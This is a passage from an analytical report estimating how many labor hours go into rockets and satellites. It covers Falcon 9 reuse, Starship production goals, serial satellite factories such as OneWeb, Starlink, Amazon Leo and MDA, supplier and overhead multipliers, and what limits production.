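The masses of the SpaceX stages are outside estimates, and the Starship figure averages its heavy booster and lighter ship. Even so, both seem to take much less labor per tonne than the external tank did. Part of the gap comes from measuring labor by the tonne. Lockheed Martin's engineers worked hard to make the tank lighter, which added hours and removed tonnes. SpaceX builds Starship from stainless steel, which is heavy but easy to weld, so Starship would take fewer hours per tonne even if SpaceX's workers were no more efficient.

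### How reuse changes the count

Reuse spreads the labor of building a booster over many flights, but each new flight adds the labor of recovering and refurbishing it. For a Falcon 9, leaving recovery aside for now:

hours per flight = second stage + (booster ÷ flights) + refurbishment × (flights − 1) ÷ flights

The last term has one fewer refurbishment than flights because a new booster doesn't need one before its first flight. SpaceX doesn't publish any of these labor figures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a booster takes 100,000 labor hours to build, a second stage takes 20,000 and a refurbishment takes 3,000, including engines.

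| Flights per booster | Building the booster | Refurbishment | Second stage | Total hours per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 2,400 | 20,000 | 42,400 |
| 25 | 4,000 | 2,880 | 20,000 | 26,880 |
| 34 | 2,940 | 2,910 | 20,000 | 25,850 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 2,925 | 20,000 | 25,425 |

These flight counts correspond to real limits on booster reuse. Some government contracts don't allow boosters that have flown more than five times. SpaceX's accountants assume a life of at most 25 flights, and its engineers have qualified the boosters for 40. By the end of March 2026, the company's most-used booster had flown 34 times.

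At 34 flights, the rocket in the example needs less than a quarter as much labor per flight as one that SpaceX throws away after a single flight. Most of the saving comes early. Going from one flight to five saves almost 78,000 hours per flight, while going from 34 to 40 saves about 400. By then, refurbishing the booster and building it take about the same amount of labor per flight, and the second stage takes more than three times as much as both together.

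The result depends heavily on the refurbishment figure. If refurbishment took 15,000 hours instead of 3,000, a flight would take 37,500 hours with a booster that flies 34 times. In this model, reuse saves labor as long as refurbishing a booster takes fewer hours than building one, however many times it flies. SpaceX says its boosters need "only minimal refurbishment". Its 24 boosters make 165 flights a year, so each flies about every 53 days, including shipping, waiting and time on the pad. That suggests refurbishment doesn't take very long, but a large crew could still put in many hours of labor in that time.

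Two other factors slightly reduce the benefit of reuse. SpaceX runs three drone ships for landings and other vessels that collect the nose cone halves. If 200 people do this work, which is another guess, they add 2,400 hours per flight. The booster also has to keep some propellant for landing, so the rocket carries less cargo. Falcon 9 can lift about 23 tonnes to low orbit if SpaceX doesn't recover the booster. If it lifts 17 tonnes when the booster lands, labor per tonne of cargo falls from 5,200 hours to 1,500 at 34 flights, a factor of 3.4 instead of 4.6.

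The fleet's 2025 numbers are more representative than a single booster's record. At the assumed hours, eight new boosters would take 800,000 hours, 157 refurbishments 471,000, and 165 second stages 3.3 million. The total is about 4.6 million hours, which is a year's work for about 2,300 full-time workers, or 27,700 hours per flight. Second stages account for 72% of it, so flying each booster more often would save very little. To cut labor much further, SpaceX would have to build the second stage in fewer hours or reuse it, as it is trying to do with Starship.

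### One ship a day

SpaceX has a long-term goal of building one Ship, the upper stage of Starship, every day. Kate Tice, a quality engineering manager at the company, repeated this goal during a test flight webcast in June 2024, according to Space.com's *SpaceX wants to build 1 Starship megarocket a day with new Starfactory*. SpaceX was then adding several hundred thousand square feet to Starfactory. It is also building the Gigabay, a hall with 24 work cells for assembling and refurbishing vehicles up to 85 meters tall, and a second Gigabay in Florida.

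At 750,000 hours per ship, the middle of the range for 2025, one ship a day would take about 137,000 full-time workers. A staff of 3,000 could build one a day only if each ship took about 16,000 hours, one forty-sixth as many. Practice alone won't reduce the hours that far, because at the aircraft curve's 20% saving per doubling of the number built, the reduction would take about 17 doublings, or 130,000 times as many ships as SpaceX had built at the start.

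The gap is easier to close than that suggests, because much of the labor in 2025 went into development and would not grow with output. SpaceX also makes about 80% of Starship in-house, so it can redesign parts and production steps together. But a factory would still have to work completely differently to deliver a ship every day. If the Texas Gigabay assembled all of them, each ship could spend an average of at most 24 days in its cell, even with no cells taken up by boosters or ships being refurbished.

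The number of ships SpaceX needs to build depends on how many times each one flies. Its plan for data centers in orbit calls for launching about a million tonnes a year, which is 10,000 flights at 100 tonnes each. If every ship flew 34 times, as the most-used Falcon booster has, SpaceX would need to build 294 ships a year, or close to one a day. If each ship flew only once, it would need to build 10,000 a year.

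Musk's nearer-term forecast would require far fewer ships. In August 2026, he told analysts that SpaceX would "probably" be flying Starship at least once a day within a year. At 34 flights per ship, 365 flights a year would wear out only about 11 ships, roughly twice the number that flew in 2025. Building the first fleet would be harder than replacing worn-out ships. If each ship took 53 days between flights, as Falcon boosters do on average, SpaceX would need 53 ships to fly one a day, and would have to finish about one a week to have them ready in a year. With a five-day turnaround, it would need only five. Musk's dates also tend to slip. On the same call, he said he expected the next Starship flight at the end of August, but it took off on September 28.

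## How much labor does a satellite take?

A mass-produced internet satellite probably takes between a few hundred and a few thousand hours of labor at the company that assembles it. A traditional one-off satellite may take several hundred thousand hours, including suppliers' work, though it is also much larger. Manufacturers don't seem to publish the hours for either kind, so these figures are estimates. For mass-produced satellites, the least reliable part of each estimate is the number of workers.

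### One-off satellites and Iridium

Manufacturers traditionally design a large satellite for one customer and build it once. These satellites cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *OneWeb and Airbus open high-volume satellite production facility in Florida*. Each weighs several tonnes and takes more than a year to build. A dedicated team works on it for most of that time. Much of the team's work, such as writing test procedures, needs to be done only once for hundreds of satellites on a factory line.

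A satellite's price puts a rough upper limit on the labor that goes into it. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million, and an hour of labor costs $150, the rate used above for rocket engines, the limit is 130,000 to 600,000 hours, including those worked at suppliers. That would employ 33 to 150 people full time for two years. For a three-tonne satellite, that is 44 to 200 hours per kilogram. The largest communications satellites cost well over $100 million, so their labor could exceed this range.

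Small one-off satellites probably take more labor per kilogram than large ones, because they need many of the same design reviews and tests. Timmermann, in *Satellite Mass-Manufacturing*, put the cost of a OneWeb satellite at 10–20% of the cost of others in its class. OneWeb's founder, Greg Wyler, told SpaceNews in 2019 that the company's target was $1 million or less per satellite, so a comparable one-off would cost $5 million to $10 million. At $150 an hour, that would pay for at most 33,000 to 67,000 hours, or 220 to 440 hours per kilogram for a 150 kg satellite. These numbers are rough because they rest on a cost target and a manufacturer's comparison with its rivals.

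Before the internet constellations, the best-known example of satellites built in series was Iridium, a satellite phone network from the 1990s. Its manufacturers reached about six satellites a month at the peak, according to Assembly Magazine's *SpaceX is Manufacturing 100-Plus Internet Satellites per Month* (2020). There is no good public headcount for the Iridium line, but at that rate, about 1.4 satellites a week, each 1,000 people working 40 hours a week would have added about 29,000 hours per satellite. Around 4,500 people would have brought the total to 130,000 hours, the low end of the ceiling for a large one-off satellite.

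### OneWeb's Florida plant

Among serial factories, labor is easiest to estimate at the Florida plant of Airbus OneWeb Satellites, because the satellite's mass, the planned production rate and several headcounts are public. *OneWeb starts to mass-produce satellites in Florida* (Brinkmann, 2019) reported that about 40 people worked there in March 2019, while the first satellites were being assembled. The company was hiring 30 more that month and planned to add another 50 starting in August, for a total of more than 120. When the plant formally opened in July, the local development agency announced 250 jobs, according to Area Development's *OneWeb Satellites and Airbus Open Production Facility on Merritt Island* (2019).

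The plant has two production lines, each capable of completing one satellite a day, according to Dubois and Klotz, in *OneWeb Satellites Plant Heralds Industry Transition To Mass Production*. On a five-day week, that makes 10 satellites:

250 people × 40 hours ÷ 10 satellites = 1,000 hours per satellite

For a 150 kg satellite, this is about 7 hours of labor per kilogram. With 120 people, it would be 480 hours per satellite, or about 3 per kilogram.

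Timmermann's slides describe the target slightly differently, as one satellite per eight-hour shift. The number of shifts doesn't affect the estimate, because 250 people working 40 hours a week supply 10,000 hours however they are scheduled. The estimate does depend on the number of working days, because the same staff finishing two satellites a day, seven days a week, would spend about 710 hours on each.

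The 1,000 hours cover only assembly and testing in Florida. Suppliers build most of the parts, and the development agency expected them to provide 3,000 jobs. For example, Brinkmann reported that the satellite's frame came from RUAG Space, which had set up its own plant about 10 miles away. Hours per kilogram therefore make the Florida plant look more efficient than it was, since much of the 150 kg arrived as finished units built by other companies.

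A bigger problem is that 10 satellites a week was the plant's rated capacity. The two lines were not ready for full production when the plant opened, and OneWeb's schedule didn't require that pace for long. SpaceNews reported that the company planned to launch 34 to 36 satellites a month, or about eight a week. OneWeb wanted all 648 satellites in orbit within two years, an average of about six a week. At that rate, 250 people would spend almost 1,700 hours on each satellite.

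Actual output was lower still. Airbus' *Constellations of opportunities* describes the launch that took the constellation past 600 satellites, which came in March 2023, about 190 weeks after the Florida plant opened. Excluding the first six satellites, which Airbus built in Toulouse, the plant averaged a little over three a week. In a 2024 announcement, Airbus said the joint venture had built more than 600 satellites at two a day, but it could have kept up that pace for only part of the period, which included the pandemic and OneWeb's bankruptcy in 2020.

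At the average rate, 250 people would have spent about 3,200 hours on each satellite, or 21 hours per kilogram. The true figure depends on how staffing changed, and would be about 1,500 hours if the plant averaged only 120 people. Timmermann's count of 300 employees would give 3,800 hours, but it seems to cover the whole joint venture, including its Toulouse office. The plant may also have finished its last satellites well before they flew. If it finished them a year earlier, it averaged 4.3 a week, and 250 people would have spent 2,300 hours on each one. A reasonable range is 1,500 to 3,800 hours per satellite, or 10 to 25 per kilogram.

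We can check these numbers against the cost target. At $150 an hour, 1,000 hours of labor cost $150,000, or 15% of Wyler's $1 million target per satellite, which leaves plenty for parts. But 3,200 hours cost $480,000, which is almost half of that target and nearly all of the $500,000 per satellite that OneWeb had originally hoped for. So either the plant used fewer than 3,200 hours per satellite, its labor cost less than $150 an hour, or the satellites cost more than planned.

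No newer figures are available for the same product. Airbus retooled the Florida plant for a larger satellite, the Arrow450. In Toulouse, it builds the replacements for OneWeb's constellation and has orders for 669 of them (Airbus, 2026). The company has not said how many people work on them.

### Starlink

SpaceX builds satellites for Starlink, its internet network, in Redmond, Washington. The plant averaged about 70 satellites a week from December 2025 to April 2026, according to GeekWire (2026), which took the figure from SpaceX's stock market filing. The filing doesn't break down SpaceX's employees by location, so calculating the labor per satellite requires an estimate of the plant's headcount.

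The table below shows how much each 1,000 workers would add, at 40 hours a week. The 2020 rate is the 120 satellites a month that SpaceX reported to US regulators. The figure for about 2023 comes from *Washington State's Space Success Story*, by Senator Maria Cantwell's office.

| Period | Satellites per week | Hours per satellite for each 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | about 28 | 1,400 |
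| About 2023 | more than 30 | less than 1,330 |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | about 70 | 570 |

Weekly output rose by a factor of 2.5 between the first and last rows. Labor per satellite fell only if SpaceX's Redmond staff grew by a smaller factor.

Daily rates for Starlink are harder to use. Dubois and Klotz gave about seven satellites a day, and in 2024 GeekWire reported that SpaceX said it could reach six. Six a day is 30 a week if the plant closes on weekends and 42 if it doesn't, which changes any estimate of hours per satellite by up to 40%.

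The known upper limits on the Redmond staff are too high to help much. If all 22,000 SpaceX employees did nothing but build satellites, each satellite would take about 12,600 hours of labor. Around 2023, the space industry in Washington state supported 13,103 jobs, including those at Blue Origin and hundreds of smaller employers. If all of those people had worked on Starlink at 30 satellites a week, each satellite would have taken about 17,500 hours.

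A more useful guess starts from Amazon, a nearby competitor, which planned to run a plant for five satellites a day with 200 people. At the same ratio, a plant that builds 70 a week would need about 560. A low guess for Redmond is therefore 500 workers, or about 290 hours per satellite. A high guess is 3,000 workers, roughly one in seven SpaceX employees, or about 1,700 hours per satellite. The high guess allows for engineers who work on future satellites as well as the current one.

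Early Starlink satellites weighed around 260 kg, according to the fan site Tesmanian. At that weight, every 1,000 workers in 2020 would have added about 5.5 hours of labor per kilogram. SpaceX has since switched to heavier satellites, so the two headcount guesses should now give less than the 1.1 and 6.5 hours per kilogram they would give at 260 kg.

### Amazon Leo

Amazon builds the satellites for its internet constellation, Amazon Leo (formerly Project Kuiper), in Kirkland, about 20 minutes' drive from SpaceX's Redmond plant. In 2024, soon after the factory opened, Amazon said it had hired more than 120 people to operate it and was aiming for 200. The factory was supposed to build up to five satellites a day.

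Amazon got close to that rate. Its first 27 satellites took six months, but by October 2026 it was making 27 a week and had built its 1,000th, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon builds 1,000th satellite, says space internet service is weeks away*. If the factory has the 200 employees it planned for, each satellite takes about 300 hours:

200 people × 40 hours ÷ 27 satellites = 296 hours per satellite

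This is less than a third of the figure for the OneWeb plant at its nameplate rate, although Amazon's satellites are much heavier. Amazon hasn't published their mass, but it planned to put 29 of them on one Atlas V, which can lift about 19 tonnes to low orbit, so each can weigh at most about 650 kg. At that mass, 300 hours per satellite is about half an hour per kilogram.

That seems too low. The goal of 200 employees dates from 2024, and the factory may have hired many more since. Amazon also does some of the work elsewhere. GeekWire reported that a logistics center in Everett, where materials stop on their way to Kirkland, would employ another 200 people. Counting both sites doubles the estimate to about 600 hours per satellite. The same article reported that more than 2,000 people worked on the whole program around Seattle, most of them in Redmond. Dividing all their hours by 27 satellites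 a week gives about 3,000 hours per satellite, or at least 4.6 hours per kilogram. Many of those 2,000 were designing satellites, antennas and software rather than supporting the factory, so 3,000 hours is too high for production alone unless the program has grown a lot.

The rapid increase in output is another reason to suspect that staffing has changed. If 120 people had spent six months on the first 27 satellites, each satellite would have taken about 4,600 hours, so 300 hours is a 94% reduction. Amazon's cumulative output rose from 27 to 1,000 over the same period, a little more than five doublings. On the aircraft learning curve, this would cut the hours by only about two-thirds. The first employees must have spent much of their time installing equipment and waiting for parts, which explains some of the remaining difference. Extra staff who don't appear in the 2024 figure could also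 account for some of it.

Accounts of the starting rate also differ. According to GeekWire, Amazon vice president Rajeev Badyal said in 2026 that the plant had been making one satellite a month just over a year earlier and could now make "tens of satellites a week". Twenty-seven satellites in six months, by contrast, is 4.5 a month. Both accounts could be true if the first few satellites took much longer than the rest.

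Amazon's average over a longer period is well below 27 satellites a week. It built nearly all of its first 1,000 in the 18 months or so before October 2026, or about 13 a week. At that rate, 200 people would have spent roughly 600 hours on each. The plant could have gone faster, but Amazon lowered its weekly targets while it waited for rockets. So 300 hours is a better estimate of the labor a satellite takes when the line is busy, and 600 is closer to the labor Amazon paid for. It isn't clear how long the plant has kept up the higher rate. On December 2, Amazon (2026) said it had completed more than a third of its first-generation constellation of 3,232 satellites, or at least 1,078. Eight weeks at 27 a week would have brought the total to about 1,200, which is consistent with that statement, but a slower rate would be too.

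Amazon is also planning a much larger factory at the Port of Seattle, which should start supporting production in 2028, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon Leo invests $2 billion in Washington satellite facilities, adding 1,400 jobs* (2026). It is meant to more than triple the program's capacity, which was 30 satellites a week in March 2026. The factory and a new research campus will together support more than 1,400 jobs. If 1,400 people built 90 satellites a week, each satellite would take about 620 hours of labor, but some of those people will work in research, and the new satellites will be different models.

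### MDA's line in Montréal

MDA Space, a Canadian manufacturer, has added a high-volume plant to its site near Montréal, which will mainly build 198 internet satellites for the operator Telesat. The expansion was to create 600 jobs, according to MDA Space's *MDA Doubles Satellite Manufacturing Capacity as It Ramps Up MDA Aurora Production* (2024), but Quebec's premier, François Legault, cited 650 existing jobs and close to 1,000 new ones in The Journal of Space Commerce's *Canadian Satellite Manufacturer Doubles Capacity*.

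The plant's nameplate rate is up to two satellites a day, or 400 a year. If 1,250 people (the 650 existing employees plus 600 new ones) each work 2,000 hours a year, a satellite takes about 6,250 hours of labor at that rate. With Legault's total of 1,650 people, it takes 8,250 hours. Counting only the 600 new jobs gives 3,000 hours, but that assumes none of the existing staff work on these satellites.

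MDA's figures are higher than Amazon's factory estimate partly because MDA's plant does more of the work. MDA Space's *Manufacturing Now Underway at New High-Volume Satellite Facility* describes workers assembling circuit boards and antennas there before other teams install them in the satellites. Some of the 650 existing employees probably also work on other projects.

MDA Space does not yet have a sustained production rate to check against. In March 2026, Tech Newsday's *MDA Space ramps up satellite production amid rising defence demand* (2026) reported that the company was producing roughly one satellite a week. If all 650 existing employees had worked on production, each satellite would have taken 26,000 hours. But the satellites that MDA launched for the phone operator Globalstar in August were the first it had delivered as prime contractor for a commercial communications constellation,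 according to MDA Space (2026). One a week may therefore be the plant's capacity rather than its actual delivery rate.

The plant may also run below its rated capacity because it has too few orders. Space Intel Report (2026) forecast only limited deliveries to Telesat in late 2026, then full production in 2027 of Telesat's 198 satellites and more than 50 for Globalstar. If MDA built 250 satellites in a year with 1,250 people, each satellite would take 10,000 hours of labor.

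### Hours per satellite and per kilogram

The estimates for serial factories range from 300 hours to more than 8,000, but much of that spread comes from which workers they count. Amazon's figure rises to about 3,000 hours when it includes engineers and other staff outside the factory. OneWeb's is 3,800 with the Toulouse office included, and MDA's is 6,250 to 8,250. These figures agree only loosely, since the three satellites have different masses and the rates are not equally reliable, but a few thousand hours seems a fair estimate for an internet satellite, including the manufacturer's support labor. The touch labor is probably several hundred hours or less at the fastest plants.

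The labor ceiling for traditional satellites includes suppliers, so a fair comparison has to include them for serial satellites too. At $150 an hour, OneWeb's target of $1 million per satellite would buy at most 6,700 hours across the whole supply chain, or one-twentieth to one-ninetieth of the ceiling for a large one-off. Much of that saving comes from making the satellite smaller. The ceiling per kilogram is still 44 hours, the same as for a three-tonne satellite that costs $20 million. Serial production would cut the ceiling per kilogram by a factor of 4.5 compared with a three-tonne satellite that costs $90 million, and by a factor of 5 to 10 compared with a one-off the size of OneWeb's.

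| Satellite | Whose hours the figure counts | Hours per satellite | Hours per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, three tonnes | Whole-chain ceiling, from a price of $20–90 million | at most 130,000–600,000 | at most 44–200 |
| Iridium, at peak | Each 1,000 workers; actual number unknown | 29,000 | not estimated |
| OneWeb, cost target | Whole-chain ceiling, from $1 million | at most 6,700 | at most 44 |
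| OneWeb, nameplate rate | 120–250 people at the Florida plant | 480–1,000 | 3–7 |
| OneWeb, average to March 2023 | 120–300 people; the high figure includes Toulouse | 1,500–3,800 | 10–25 |
| Starlink, 2025–26 | Guess of 500–3,000 people at Redmond | 290–1,700 | less than 1.1–6.5 |
| Amazon Leo, October 2026 rate | 200 planned factory staff | 300 | at least 0.5 |
| Amazon Leo, October 2026 rate | 2,000 program staff around Seattle, as of 2024 | 3,000 | at least 4.6 |
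| MDA, nameplate rate | 1,250–1,650 people at the Montréal site | 6,250–8,250 | not estimated |

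## How much labor is hidden in suppliers, engineering and overhead?

Each hour of work on an aerospace factory floor probably comes with another five to eight hours of work by engineers, managers and suppliers. This estimate is rough because it combines 1990s statistics on American missile and rocket plants with later ones on aerospace as a whole. It is also an average, and the suppliers' share varies by company. Suppliers did most of the work behind a OneWeb satellite, while SpaceX does most of its work itself.

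### Engineers and overhead inside the plant

US statistical agencies sort factories by industry code. Code 336414 covers plants that make complete guided missiles and space vehicles, including prototypes, according to Ask Kodiak's *Guided Missile and Space Vehicle Manufacturing*. It fits the space industry poorly because it mixes rockets with missiles and leaves out sites that only do research and development. It also leaves out satellites, which the agencies count as communications equipment.

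The best breakdown of who works in these plants is old. *Industry Trends*, a US Commerce Department table, lists 48,700 employees in 1999, of whom 14,900 (31%) were production workers. Touch labor was probably a smaller share, because official counts of production workers generally include people who inspect parts, maintain machines and run warehouses.

Employment in these plants fell by half between 1992 and 1999, but the share of production workers stayed between 31% and 36% because companies cut support staff about as fast as production staff. If engineering and overhead were fixed costs, that share should have dropped. A single program may behave differently over a year or two, as the RS-25 seems to have done, but higher volume may not reduce support labor's share as much as that example suggests.

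The assumption that one job means 2,000 hours a year is close to the aerospace average. PwC's *Aerospace Industry's Contribution to the US Economy* (2025) counted 545,400 direct aerospace jobs in 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Manufacturing* gives 1,080 million hours for that year, or 1,980 per job. Production staff tend to work longer weeks, averaging 44.6 hours across transportation equipment manufacturing in October 2026, compared with 42.3 for all employees, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau. Estimates that assume a 40-hour week may therefore be about a tenth too low for production staff.

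### Suppliers

Area Development reported that the local development agency forecast 250 jobs at OneWeb's Florida plant and 3,000 at its suppliers. That is 12 supplier jobs for every job at the plant. If all 3,250 people had worked full time on 10 satellites a week, each satellite would have taken 13,000 hours of labor, compared with 1,000 for the plant alone.

For aerospace as a whole, the ratio is much lower. It is usually estimated with an employment requirements table, which counts the jobs at each step as one industry buys from another. The Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries* uses such tables from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For every $1 million of aerospace products sold to final customers, it gives 2.13 jobs at aerospace companies and 3.85 at suppliers, or 1.8 supplier jobs for each aerospace job. The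 supplier jobs include those at companies that provide machinery and buildings as well as materials.

Two other estimates are lower. The Aerospace Industries Association's *2024 Facts & Figures* puts about 1.3 million of the 2.2 million jobs in aerospace and defense in the supply chain, or 1.4 for each job at the companies that make the final products. PwC counted 1.6 million jobs in total, with 1.9 other jobs for each direct job, but that includes "induced" jobs, such as those at restaurants where aerospace workers spend their wages. Induced jobs aren't part of the labor that goes into a rocket. If they make up the same proportion as in the Economic Policy Institute's figures, removing them leaves about one supplier job for each direct job.

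There are 1 to 1.8 supplier jobs for each job at the final manufacturer, so total labor is 2 to 2.8 times the manufacturer's own. The manufacturer's staff work about three hours in total for each hour of production labor. Multiplying the two gives six to nine hours of total labor for each hour on the factory floor.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics removed all its employment requirements tables in February 2026 because some of the underlying data on value added were wrong, according to its *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*. It isn't clear whether the error affects the Economic Policy Institute's analysis, which is several years older. The tables also cover only jobs in the United States, so they miss the labor in imported parts.

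Even so, they are useful for testing OneWeb's figure. At 2,000 hours per job, $1 million of aerospace products takes about 12,000 hours along the whole supply chain. For communications equipment, the category that includes satellites, the Economic Policy Institute gives 3.77 direct and supplier jobs per $1 million, or 7,500 hours. OneWeb wanted each satellite to cost $1 million or less, so 13,000 hours per satellite is high but possible. The figure is not believable at the plant's actual average of just over three satellites a week. Each satellite would then have taken about 40,000 hours, and $1 million would have paid only $25 an hour, with nothing left for materials. Either suppliers employed far fewer than 3,000 people on the project or the satellites cost much more than planned.

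The same figures show that the price ceilings used above for engines, rockets and satellites are too low for the whole supply chain, though they are reasonable for a manufacturer and its specialized suppliers. At the $150 an hour used for the ceilings, $1 million buys 6,700 hours. The Aerospace Industries Association gives four jobs, or 8,000 hours, per $1 million of final sales, and the Economic Policy Institute's figure for aerospace is 12,000 hours. At those rates, a $100 million RS-25 would take 800,000 to 1.2 million hours, above the ceiling of 660,000. The industry averages are higher because many people far up the supply chain, such as truck drivers and steelworkers, cost much less than $150 an hour.

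SpaceX is at the other extreme from OneWeb. It makes 80% of Starship in-house, but doesn't say whether that is a share of the parts or of the cost. If it is a share of the cost, and suppliers use as much labor per dollar as SpaceX does, suppliers work one hour for every four on SpaceX's payroll. At an average aerospace company, only 36% to 50% of the hours are in-house. If SpaceX and an average company used the same total labor to build the same rocket, SpaceX would have about twice as many hours on its own payroll. The difference may be smaller, because the industry ratios include labor all the way back to mines and toolmakers, while the 80% probably accounts only for what SpaceX buys directly.

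ULA's payroll hours per launch are more than three times SpaceX's, even though ULA buys its main engines. Adding suppliers' hours to both would probably widen the gap.

### A ceiling from SpaceX's payroll

SpaceX reported over 22,000 full-time employees on March 31, 2026, and 2,213 tonnes of payload put into orbit in 2025. At 2,000 hours a year each:

22,000 people × 2,000 hours ÷ 2,213,000 kg = 20 hours per kilogram

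The figure has barely changed since. The company launched 1,041 tonnes in the first half of 2026 (SpaceX, 2026), which works out to 21 hours of labor per kilogram.

This is a ceiling on in-house labor because it charges every employee's time to the payloads, and a lot of that time went into other things:

- Starship took up a large part of the company's engineering effort in 2025 but delivered no payload to orbit.
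- SpaceX makes about 200,000 Starlink user terminals a week, which stay on the ground.
- Other employees run an internet service with more than 10 million subscribers.
- The headcount includes people who build data centers, develop the Grok chatbot and run the social network X. They joined through the acquisition of xAI in February 2026, so in 2025 they didn't even work for SpaceX.

About 1,900 of the tonnes were SpaceX's own payloads, mostly Starlink satellites, so the hours cover building the satellites as well as launching them. The other 312 tonnes belonged to customers. For those, SpaceX's hours cover little more than the launch, because someone else employed the people who built the satellites.

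A rough estimate of the labor that went into flight hardware is much lower. In the worked example above, building and refurbishing Falcon rockets took about 2,300 people. Adding the guess of 500 to 3,000 for the Redmond satellite plant gives 2,800 to 5,300 people, or 2.5 to 5 hours per kilogram, which is an eighth to a quarter of the ceiling. This estimate leaves out launch crews and most of the company's engineers and managers, so the total labor needed to put a kilogram into orbit is between this estimate and the ceiling.

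The ceiling of 20 hours per kilogram could be too low. If employees averaged 60 hours a week, it would rise to 30. It also leaves out part-time staff, contractors and suppliers. If suppliers did 20% of the work across the whole company, as they may for Starship, including their work would raise the ceiling from 20 hours to 25.

### Labor's share of the cost

Payroll data is easier to find than hours, so labor's share of cost is a convenient substitute. Mewayz's *Guided Missile and Space Vehicle Manufacturing* and its companion pages on propulsion units and other parts give figures that appear to be official but have no year.

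| Industry | Employees | Payroll, $ billion | Receipts, $ billion | Payroll as a share of receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete missiles and space vehicles | 36,107 | 5.23 | 19.49 | 27% |
| Propulsion units and their parts | 36,373 | 4.59 | 19.88 | 23% |
| Other parts | 6,951 | 0.75 | 2.49 | 30% |
| Total | 79,431 | 10.57 | 41.86 | 25% |

Payroll is therefore about a quarter of these companies' revenue. It doesn't include most benefits, such as health insurance. Adding 30% to payroll to cover them would bring labor's share to about a third. That agrees with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Share for Manufacturing*, which puts labor at 33.4% of the cost of production in all US aerospace manufacturing in 2022.

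Production workers account for only a small part of this. In 1999 their wages came to $817 million, or 5.5% of the value of the missiles and space vehicles their plants shipped. Even if robots had done all their work for free, the direct saving on wages would have been about that share of the price.

Economists often compare payroll with value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it pays for materials, parts and services. There doesn't seem to be a recent value-added figure for these plants. If they spent half their revenue on those inputs, payroll would be about 50% of value added.

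Labor's share is also larger when counted across the whole supply chain, because much of the money a manufacturer pays its suppliers goes to their workers. Suppose every company in the chain spends 30 cents of each dollar it receives on its staff and 50 cents on purchases. The final manufacturer's workers get 30 cents of the customer's dollar, its direct suppliers' workers get 15, the next tier of suppliers' workers get 7.5, and so on. The total approaches 60 cents.

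Industry data give a similar result. Four jobs per $1 million of final sales, at the Aerospace Industries Association's average labor income of $112,000, come to 45% of sales. The Economic Policy Institute's six jobs would come to 60% if they paid an average of $100,000, which is a guess. So labor is about a third of the cost at the factory and about half across the whole supply chain. The other half goes to profit, taxes, imports, and the owners of land and equipment.

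These shares are a poor substitute for hours, partly because people's pay differs. Suppose a plant uses 100 hours of technicians' time at $50 an hour and 100 hours of engineers' time at $100. The technicians work half the hours but account for only a third of the labor cost, so cost shares understate how much of the work happens on the factory floor. They also understate the work done by suppliers that pay less than the final manufacturer, including those in countries with lower wages.

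Labor's share can also change while production methods stay the same. If a company with little competition doubles its price, labor's share of that price falls by half, though each unit takes as many hours as before. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labor's share of aerospace costs fell from 38% in 1987 to 23% in 2017, then rose by 10 percentage points in five years. Most of that rise came in 2019 and 2020, when aircraft deliveries collapsed and manufacturers probably kept more workers than they needed.

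## What limits production today: workers or something else?

In most cases with a public record, a lack of launches, parts, new orders or a working design held back rocket and satellite production more than a shortage of workers did. The clearest exception is the New Orleans plant where Boeing builds SLS stages, which had too few experienced workers. Companies rarely publish what limits their production, so some of these conclusions are much more certain than others.

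### How to recognize a labor-limited plant

A plant is labor-limited if more or faster workers alone would raise its throughput. The most direct test is to add a shift. A week has 168 hours, so a machine whose operators work a single 40-hour shift is idle about three-quarters of the time. If that machine is the bottleneck, a second shift could nearly double the plant's output. But if the bottleneck is a vacuum chamber that already runs day and night, adding a shift everywhere else will only lengthen the queue for the chamber.

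Outsiders seldom see the result of such a change, so they rely on weaker signs. Vacancies and overtime are the easiest to find, but both can mislead. A company may be hiring for its next product, and staff often work overtime to catch up after parts arrive late. The 44.6-hour average week for production staff in US transportation equipment plants suggests some overtime, but that category also includes cars, ships and aircraft. Machines or half-built hardware standing idle because no qualified worker is free would be better evidence.

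Other limits have different signs. If finished units pile up in storage, the plant is building them faster than customers can take them or rockets can launch them. If many units are complete except for the same part, the supplier of that part is the limit. Engines waiting for a test stand point to a shortage of stands. A company that slows its line on purpose probably has too few orders or nowhere to send the product.

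A plant can also be labor-limited only up to a point, because its throughput is the lowest of several rates:

throughput = the lowest rate that workers, machines, parts, tests, launches or orders allow

Suppose the invented plant from earlier, where 500 people build 10 units a week, makes satellites. Suppliers can deliver parts for 11 a week, rockets can carry 12, and the test chambers can handle 14. Hiring 50 more people would raise output to 11 a week. Hiring another 50 would add nothing, because there would be no parts for them to assemble. The plant is labor-limited today, but adding workers alone can raise its output by only 10%.

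A plant's staffing can also depend on how many satellites the company expects to launch. A manager who expects enough rockets to launch 10 satellites a week won't hire enough people to build 20. Everyone on the floor may be busy, and extra workers would finish more satellites, but those satellites would sit in a warehouse. The verdicts below therefore count workers as the limit only if the company wanted more output and couldn't find, train or organize the people to produce it.

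| Case | Main limit on output | Were the factory's workers the limit? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS stages at Michoud | Skill, funding and changes of plan | Partly | High that skill mattered, low on how much |
| RS-25 engine | Nozzles and turbopumps | Partly | Medium |
| Raptor engine, 2021 | Engine design and production problems | Probably not the main one | Low |
| Vulcan rocket, to early 2025 | Late engines, then failures and certification | Not at the rocket factory; unclear at the engine maker | Medium |
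| Amazon Leo satellites | Launches | No | High |
| Starlink V3 satellites | Starship | No | High |
| US military's low-orbit constellation | Laser terminals and encryption devices | No for assembly, partly for engineering | Medium |
| OneWeb's Florida plant | Money and launches, then orders | No | High once it had filled the order, medium before |
| Starship, 2025–26 | Unfinished design, pads and approvals | Probably not | Medium |

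### Where skill was short

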